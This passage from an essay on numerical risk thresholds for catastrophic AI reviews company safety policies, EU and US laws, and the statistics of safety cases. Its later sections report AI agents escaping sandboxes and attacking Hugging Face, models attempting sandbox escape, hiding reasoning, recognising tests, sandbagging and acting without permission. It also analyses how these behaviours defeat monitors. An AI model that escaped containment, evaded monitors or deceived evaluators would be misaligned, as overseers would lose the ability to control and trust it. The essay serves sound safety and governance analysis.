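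Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that no supplier could foresee all the consequences or fairly be held responsible for them. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already hold people responsible for only some of the effects they cause, and that regulators can specify which effects a threshold covers. They think thresholds make most sense where a single event could do enormous harm and no downstream company could be held responsible for it. An AGI that escapes its developer's control fits this description well.

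The most serious difficulty is the lack of reliable risk estimates, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now rather than determine them. An estimate above the threshold might require a company to let outside experts run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. If nobody has that power, though, the company can still go ahead with the release after notifying them.

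### Harms, costs and errors

Choosing the number involves three trade-offs, all of which are value judgements.

People have to decide how much harm the benefits are worth. Shipping regulators did this by using company revenue to estimate how much benefit society gets from aviation for each death, then applying the same ratio to ships. For AI, this method would miss much of what people hope for, because a scientific discovery that everyone can use for free may never appear in a company's revenue.

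Regulators also have to decide how much weight to give the cost of precautions. They could allow more risk where precautions are expensive, or they could set a fixed upper limit and consider costs only below it, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive does. A fixed limit is better for extinction risk, because a risk is just as deadly when it is expensive to remove.

Finally, regulators have to decide which kind of error is worse. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, and estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A regulator who mainly fears a catastrophe would stop every system with an estimate above 1 in 100,000, and would sometimes stop a harmless one. One more worried about losing the benefits would stop only systems with estimates above 1 in 1,000. The cautious regulator has the better case when the harm is irreversible and people can wait for better evidence, but stopping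 a system also leads to deaths if it would have cured diseases.

### Russell's limit and the Compton constant

Very few people have proposed a numerical risk threshold for AI. Copying one from another industry doesn't help much, because the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has asked companies to prove that they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. In a comment released with the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in December 2025, he described that level as in line with requirements for nuclear reactors and complained that companies instead admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three.

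If losing control meant that everyone died, Russell's limit would allow 80 expected deaths a year. A one-in-ten risk spread evenly over 40 years would be about 260,000 times the limit. The comparison with reactors supports a strict limit, but not this particular figure. Russell's number is much stricter than the British nuclear limits on an individual's risk of death and much looser than the limit obtained by scaling HSE's criterion for 50 deaths up to extinction, so it is best understood as a judgement about how careful people should be.

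In May 2025, Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, which is the quantity that needs a limit. He named it the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton, who gave a three-in-a-million figure for the atomic bomb test. The name is slightly unfortunate because Bethe said Compton had made up that figure.

Tegmark and three co-authors at MIT began the calculation in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They measured how often a weaker AI system could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. They set the gap between the two systems at 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates playing strength. A chess player with that advantage would expect to score about 91% of the points. The overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in the debate game and less than 14%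 of the time in the others.

Tegmark estimates that a race to AGI has a Compton constant above 90%. The games don't establish this, because they are much simpler than supervising a real AGI, and nobody knows how large the gap in ability would be or what other safeguards people would use. But other people can criticise a published calculation. He hoped that if several companies arrived at similar figures, governments would find the political will to agree on safety rules.

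Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern it, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. He accepts that nobody can reduce the risk to precisely zero but thinks the right choices can make it very small. He is right that the risk isn't fixed, and this is a reason to have a threshold. Developers need some way to tell whether their choices have made the risk small enough, and "very small" could mean one in a thousand to one person and one in a hundred million to another.

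### Consensus in place of a number

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) sets conditions for developing superintelligence but no probability threshold. It calls for a prohibition on development until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably and strong public support. Russell, who signed it, described this as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

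The conditions for ending the prohibition avoid false precision, and requiring public support gives a say to people whom no company would consult. But scientists still have to agree on what "safely" means. The prohibition will never end if it means absolute safety, and any lower standard requires someone to specify how much risk is acceptable.

A consensus can also hide a large risk. Suppose 90 of 100 experts put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred million, and the other ten put it at 10%. Many people would call this a broad consensus that superintelligence is safe, yet the average estimate is 1%. The conditions are more convincing as a rule about who should decide, used alongside a threshold that defines what they are deciding.

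### Per system, per year or in total

A 1% limit on the risk of catastrophe is ambiguous unless it specifies the period it covers. If the risk is 1% every year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 40 years is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, which leaves a total risk of about 33%. Someone who would accept the yearly risk might well reject the total.

To keep the total risk of catastrophe below 1% over 40 years, the yearly risk must stay below about 1 in 4,000. If three developers share this allowance equally, each may add 1 in 12,000 a year. If each of them releases four systems a year, the limit for one release is about 1 in 48,000. If the 1% limit applied to each release instead, and every release carried that much risk, the chance of catastrophe over the 480 releases in 40 years would be about 99%.

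These totals assume that the risks are independent. If all the systems shared a hidden flaw, they would tend to fail together or not at all, and the total would be lower, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on the lower total without evidence.

The range of harms a threshold covers also matters. American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. An AI developer with separate limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control should check the total risk they allow.

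Koessler and colleagues also list time period, geographic scope and indirect effects among the details to decide when setting a threshold. A limit on harm within 12 months might suit a company's yearly planning, but it would miss a biological weapon that takes three years to build. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on people who live near the plant, whereas an AI system can do harm anywhere in the world. A release that harms nobody directly may still be dangerous if it leads a rival to rush, and a limit on direct harm alone would not cover that danger.

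### A baseline that moves

Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline. Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks. They would measure the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. For a danger that AI creates, such as a system escaping human control, the baseline is zero, so all of the risk is marginal.

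The effect of a limit on added risk depends on whether the baseline includes the AI systems already in use. Suppose a company may release a system if it adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe, compared with the systems already available. The yearly risk starts at 0.1%, and each new system adds 0.1 points before becoming part of the baseline for the next one. After 20 releases the yearly risk is 2.1%, although every release passed the test. With three companies each releasing four systems a year, this would take 20 months. If the baseline had stayed at 0.1%, the second release would have failed.

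Marginal risk can be zero for every company while the total risk is high. For example, two companies might sell equally capable systems, either of which would enable terrorists to make a pathogen, creating a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. If one company withdrew its system, the terrorists would use the other, so each company can truthfully say that its system adds no risk. The risk would disappear only if both companies withdrew their systems.

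Judging a system by its marginal risk has a reasonable defence. If anyone can already download a system with a dangerous ability, a company that withholds a similar one disappoints its customers without protecting anyone. This defence works for misuse, because attackers need only one system. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a second system that might escape adds to the total risk.

Fixing the date of the baseline prevents the slow climb. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does something like this for new kinds of biological weapon. The test is whether a system could replace rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The policy suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline, so that later systems can't make the test easier to pass.

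### What Anthropic promises

At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways, and have mostly used capability. Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, which also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

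Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are demanding. For example, before using AI that can dramatically speed up AI research, a developer should make a strong argument that not even its own chief executive could use the system to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

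The current policy uses phrases such as "strong argument" and "significantly more likely" instead of probabilities, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses similar language. One heading in that report describes severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment as "very unlikely", and another says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the remaining risk could be as high as 2%. If they mean 0.1% and 90%, it is at most 1 in 10,000. Changes in risk are equally hard to interpret. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for one category of risk from "very low" to "low" that August, after its models had carried out cyberattacks during tests.

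Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a system's benefits justify its risks, and the company must publish its reasons. If it relies heavily on marginal risk, it must also explain how its systems compare with competitors', and both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, must approve. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a system poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. This is a good rule because it prevents a moving baseline from hiding the total risk, although it does not limit that risk.

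When Anthropic must delay also depends on its competitors. If it has AI that can automate AI research, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with AI this capable or close to it has good safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing.

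The company's reason is that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Whether stopping would make the world less safe depends on how much it would change the other developers' behavior. Suppose the careful developer's systems carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and its rivals' systems carry 3%, for a total of about 4%. If it stops, the total falls to 3% if its rivals don't change. Stopping is harmful only if their risk then rises above about 4%, perhaps because they no longer feel pressure to match a safer company. That is possible, but a company that uses this argument should have to support it with evidence.

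GovAI thinks honesty about such constraints is, on balance, better than a commitment the company would not keep. The blogger thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised the company for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, as thezvi relates in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. These views are compatible, because a promise that a company would break is worth little, but a more honest statement still leaves the public without the protection the promise seemed to offer.

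### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Events in November 2026 showed that even a capability threshold can require a lot of judgement. Under its policy, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if AI could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI research speeds up dramatically, probably because of automation. A speed-up is dramatic if Anthropic sees or expects twice the usual rate of progress. If the combined effect of computing power and better algorithms normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at twice the rate, as much as in two normal years.

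*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A document dated the day before says that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns where the company's research is heading and the earlier document concerns a single model.

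Acting on a forecast is sensible, since safeguards take time to build. But the public cannot learn from either statement whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10. Under the policy, meeting the threshold calls for much stronger security, closer monitoring of AI development and, in some cases, outside review. It does not by itself require a pause.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

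OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A system reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to such harm easier, and the "Critical" level if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High systems, and also during development for Critical ones. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leadership decides whether they do. The framework does not quantify the likelihood of severe harm.

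OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced Astra, the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold had some effect before OpenAI was sure Astra had crossed it. On 7 August, the company paused internal work on Astra until it could meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. A limit based on a probability might instead have led to weeks of argument about the estimate.

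The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The last condition is a useful check, but it measures any increase from a level of risk that the rival has already raised. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

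Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works similarly. Its 2025 version sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that undermines human control. Before the company releases a system that has reached one of these levels, its own governance bodies must judge the case for the system's safety adequate. The framework does not specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe, and it states that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

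Each of the three companies has left itself some room to respond to what the others do. In their discussion of baselines, Koessler and colleagues warned that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected its competitors to do so. A regulator could remove that excuse by holding every company to the same limit. Koessler and colleagues also think that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

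### The EU, California and New York

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter must sort each major risk into tiers defined by capability, and may also use estimated risk to define them. It must explain why its criteria make the risk acceptable, add a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable. This comes closer to a real risk threshold than the company policies do, because the developer has to consider the overall risk and justify its standard to regulators. But the developer still chooses the standard, and the Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

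California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It does not define how likely a harm must be to count as "material", or set a level of risk above which a system can't be released. It also puts 51 deaths and human extinction in the same category, so it provides no basis for deciding how much stricter the limit for extinction should be.

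New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A court could have decided what risk was unreasonable, though the bill still set no numerical limit on it. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, dropped the ban and adopted wording close to California's.

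None of these documents would automatically forbid the imagined AGI system with a 1% chance of causing extinction. Under the Code, its developer would have to judge the risk acceptable and justify that judgment. In California, the developer would have to follow its own published framework, which could include an exception based on what competitors do.

| Policy or law | Acceptable probability | Who decides what is acceptable | Allowance for competitors' conduct |
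|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | None stated | Its executives, with its board and trust if marginal risk is important | Yes, the duty to delay depends on its lead and on rivals' safety measures |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 version | None stated | Its leadership | Yes, it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 text | None stated | Its governance bodies | Yes, adoption may depend on other developers |
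| EU Code of Practice | None stated | The developer, which must justify its criteria | None in the acceptance criteria |
| California's SB 53 | None stated | The developer | None, but the developer's own framework may include one |
| New York's RAISE Act, final version | None stated | The developer | None, but the developer's own framework may include one |

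## Showing that a threshold has been met

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that an AGI system causes human extinction. The developer then has to show that its system meets the limit. This is hard because a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction and one with a 1 in 100 chance will usually both look harmless when people first run them.

### The rule of three

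Suppose testers run a system *n* times, the runs are independent, and nothing goes wrong. If each run has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any *p* that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest *p* they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

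*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, n independent runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A hundred clean runs therefore show only that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs, and 1 in a million takes 3 million. A single failure among those 3 million would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

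A yearly limit also implies a much lower limit for each task. If a system performs a billion tasks a year and the yearly chance of catastrophe must stay below 1 in 10,000, the limit for one task is 1 in 10 trillion. Testers would need 30 trillion clean runs, as many tasks as the system would perform in 30,000 years.

### Littlewood and Strigini on software

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that a complex program meets a limit such as one dangerous failure in a billion hours. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failure. The observer should then put the chance of another *t* hours without failure at

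*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to give it a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

Engineers usually have some opinion of a system before they test it, and they could object that their knowledge of its design should count. Littlewood and Strigini agree, but calculate that 1,000 hours of testing can justify even odds of a million hours without failure only for someone who believed in nearly those odds beforehand. The test adds very little, so the earlier belief needs good support of its own.

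Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one military control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 1,000 such faults would still fail about every five years. A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the one it fixed.

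A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next product will meet a safety threshold. If a method has produced *n* successful products in a row, and people know nothing else about it, they should estimate the chance that the next one succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the estimated chance of failure is still 1 in 12. This estimate also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

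Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic message was still valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but doubts about the simulation's realism then mattered more than the number of runs. They also said they had not set a single numerical limit on what engineers can show about every system. A shutdown program of a few lines is much easier to assess than an air traffic control network, and an AGI would be far more complex than either.

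### Tests that differ from use

Researchers cannot use repeated trials to measure the chance that an AGI causes extinction. They can only count less serious events that might come before a catastrophe, such as attempts to escape from a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain the system. If 30,000 trials produce no attempts, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of attempts in similar trials. To estimate the chance of extinction from that limit, researchers also need an argument about how catastrophes happen.

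The trials also have to resemble real use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in an essay published by the company that more capable systems work in environments increasingly different from those they were trained in, which makes it hard to be sure how they will act. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured when some employees were given access to it. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures.

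The problem is worse if the system can recognise tests. Suppose testers run 30,000 trials without a failure, but the system recognises 99% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 trials show how it acts when it thinks the situation is real, so the bound on its failure rate in real situations is 1% instead of 1 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, there is no bound. Adding tests of the same kind barely helps, but making them harder to recognise could help a great deal.

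OpenAI published guidelines for safer training in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set levels of recognition that would block further progress. Models often write out their reasoning step by step, and this sometimes shows that they suspect a test. The guidelines would keep the programs that grade a model during training from seeing this reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to hide what it is doing. That is a good precaution, but a model might still recognise a test without writing it down.

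### When the safety argument is wrong

A calculation can give a much lower probability than any test could support. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance that a physicist has made a mistake somewhere is far greater.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for such mistakes. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. The total risk is

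P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A risk assessment normally gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is. The total is then

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the assessment. As in the drinking-water example, almost all of the risk comes from the chance of a flaw.

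A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in an argument is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or its calculations contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

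If the argument behind a risk estimate of one in a billion is flawed, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. The objection that a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk is therefore fair for an estimate of 50%, but not for one this low. The correction also matters much less for high estimates, since adding one in a million to a 10% risk makes no important difference.

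The other 1 in 1,000 figure, for the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, suits colliders better than AGI. There are other reasons to expect the Earth to survive even if a physicist's argument is wrong, whereas a flawed safety argument for an AGI leaves people with a very capable system that nobody has shown to be safe. Someone who thinks such a system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe should put the total risk in the example at 1 in 10,000. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would put it close to 1 in 1,000.

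Ord and colleagues point out that adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that a safety case rests on a mistake. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, and the versions failed together more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two safety arguments for AGI could similarly share a wrong assumption, such as that the system can't tell when it is being tested.

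### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but that the debate about applying them to advanced AI is still new. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so a safety case can't replace a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

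*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer could write a safety case. The main claim might be that a system has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe during a year of use. The developer describes the system and where it will run, including the people and software around it, and lists unacceptable outcomes, such as the system escaping or helping someone make a biological weapon. It then has to justify its assumptions, for example that nobody can steal the model. Finally, it argues that the system's parts are unlikely to cause any of these outcomes, either alone or together. Evidence must support each claim, either directly or through smaller claims.

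The arguments fall into four types:

- An inability argument holds that the system couldn't cause the harm even without restrictions.
- A control argument holds that it couldn't do so with the developer's restrictions in place.
- A trustworthiness argument holds that it could cause the harm but won't.
- A deference argument relies on the judgement of another AI system that people have good reason to believe.

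A developer's safety case can omit a danger that the developer hasn't thought of, and reviewers who read only that case may not notice. A British inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod military aircraft raised a similar concern. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that regulators hear both sides. This works well against bias and carelessness, but not against a danger that neither side has thought of.

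### An inability argument in detail

A developer may claim that its chatbot couldn't help terrorists make a biological weapon. Testers can't safely check this directly, so they give the chatbot easier tasks, such as answering questions about the basic biology involved. A chatbot that can't answer those questions presumably can't guide someone through the whole process.

A high score would show that the system has the tested ability, but a low score might only mean that the testers prompted it poorly or that it deliberately underperformed. To rule this out, the testers fine-tune the system (train it further on examples of experts doing the task). If it still fails, the claim that it lacks the ability is much stronger. The complete argument needs all of the claims in this table, which follows the structure from Clymer and colleagues.

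| Claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can't do the test tasks can't cause the harm | Experts compare the tasks with each known route to a weapon | A route that doesn't need the tested skills |
| The system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning | Low scores after training on experts' examples | A high score |
| Fine-tuning would have revealed a hidden ability | Research on when fine-tuning works, which is still limited | Too few examples, a different way of doing the task, or a system that resists the training |
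| The system won't gain the ability later | Continued testing and forecasts of its progress | Learning from conversations, or retraining by someone who has a copy |
| The testers are about as resourceful as the attackers | Estimates of the attackers' skill and money | New software that lets the same model do much more |

If these five claims are independent and each has a 97% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 86%. The developer can raise this chance with a margin of safety. If the system fails even very easy versions of the tasks, a somewhat better attacker or a small gain in ability is unlikely to matter. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of a system that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

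But they expect any system that could automate half of all cognitive work to have some dangerous abilities, such as making enough money online to keep copies of itself running. An AGI could by definition automate more than half, so its developer would have to rely mainly on other arguments.

### Control after the Hugging Face incident

The simplest control argument is that a system can't do harm outside its sandbox because it can't get out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of the isolation meant to contain them during a test and attacked Hugging Face. A safety case that relied on that isolation would have been wrong.

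OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accepts that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors them whenever they are used internally with tools, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It describes four layers of protection, designed so that if one fails, the others can prevent or limit the harm.

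If each of four layers independently stopped 90% of escape attempts, 1 in 10,000 would get past them all. But an agent clever enough to defeat the sandbox is more likely to fool a monitor too. If the first layer stopped 90% of attempts and each of the others stopped only half of those that reached it, 1 in 80 would get through. To support the 1 in 10,000 figure, a developer would need evidence about attempts that had already beaten one layer, and such attempts may be too rare to study outside deliberate tests.

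### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Under the guidelines of September 2026, a developer should have a safety case before starting reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. They cover alignment, containment and monitoring during training, but not the model's later use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

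IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the training run. The run would also pause automatically if nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time. These vetoes are a safeguard, but everyone who holds one works for a company that wants the run to go ahead.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full guidelines would be a great improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and wants developers to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if they prevent it. The second suggestion would also produce better statistics. If successful escapes are too rare to measure, attempts may still be common enough to show whether a change in training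 has helped.

The same post describes a case in which testing did affect a decision. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it proved less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more willing to go ahead without permission. Showing that a model is too unreliable to release takes far less evidence than showing that it is safe.

On 30 November, OpenAI went further and proposed that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, starting with evidence that they can reliably monitor the model (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). To tell when a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI would use several tests together with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας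 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Even a perfect measure of capability would show only when developers must present their evidence about monitoring, not whether that evidence is good enough.

### What outside assessors can check

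In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at the company for four months. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, Apollo will assess four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers:

- Training did not give them an incentive to do so.
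- Demanding tests do not lead them to do so.
- They have not tried to do so during internal use.
- People could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

The evidence for the third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose monitors examine 100,000 internal tasks and find no attempts. If they would catch 90% of attempts, the rule of three puts the rate below about 1 in 30,000. If they would catch only 1%, the upper bound rises to about 1 in 330. Apollo's work on detection could therefore be worth more than a much longer record without incidents.

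Readers will not see everything that Apollo sees, because OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

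### From an escape rate to a risk rating

In August 2026, Anthropic changed its rating for one category of risk from "very low" to "low", which shows that new evidence can alter a company's rating. But readers can't tell from a word like "low" how much of the rating comes from measurement and how much from judgement.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports Anthropic's disclosure that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. A rate this high is easy to measure. If there were 15 attempts in 1,000 runs, the true rate under those conditions would probably be between 0.8% and 2.5%.

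The risk of catastrophe is this rate multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe. If containment stopped all but 1 in 10,000 attempts, a million similar runs would lead to one or two escapes. Whether that is a low risk depends on what the model could do after escaping, which counting sandbox attempts can't show. The rate in ordinary use may also differ from the rate in tests, especially if the testers deliberately gave the model a reason to escape.

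### How reliable a safety case has to be

Suppose an AGI developer presents a safety case that puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 100,000, below the regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000. The regulator thinks there would be a 1 in 50 chance of extinction if the case were flawed. By Ord and colleagues' formula, the total risk meets the limit only if the chance of a flaw is below about 1 in 220.

A regulator who had only the developer's record could use Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which puts the chance of a flaw in the next safety case at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* sound ones in a row. The developer would need about 220 sound cases in a row to meet the risk limit. David Robinson, the safety lead who left OpenAI in 2026, oversaw safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced systems. Even if all 12 reports had been sound safety cases, the chance of a flaw in the next would be 1 in 14, and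 the total risk would be about 0.14%, or 14 times the limit.

Good evidence about the AGI itself could justify more confidence than the record alone. But Robinson argues that current tests can't guarantee that models will behave safely after deployment, and OpenAI's experience with the sandbox and with long tasks supports his argument. Each new system is also more capable than the last, which makes earlier successes less relevant.

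Littlewood and Strigini thought that when engineers can't show that a system meets its limit, people can refuse to use it, use it with limited confidence, or set a less strict limit, at least at first. They regarded setting a less strict limit as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. A regulator who licenses an AGI on weak evidence is making the same kind of decision, and should tell the public that the system may not meet the original limit.

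## Deciding when nobody can agree on the probability

A regulator who can't verify that an AGI meets a risk limit may turn to expert opinion, but experts' estimates of the risk range from almost zero to near certainty.

### What the estimates measure

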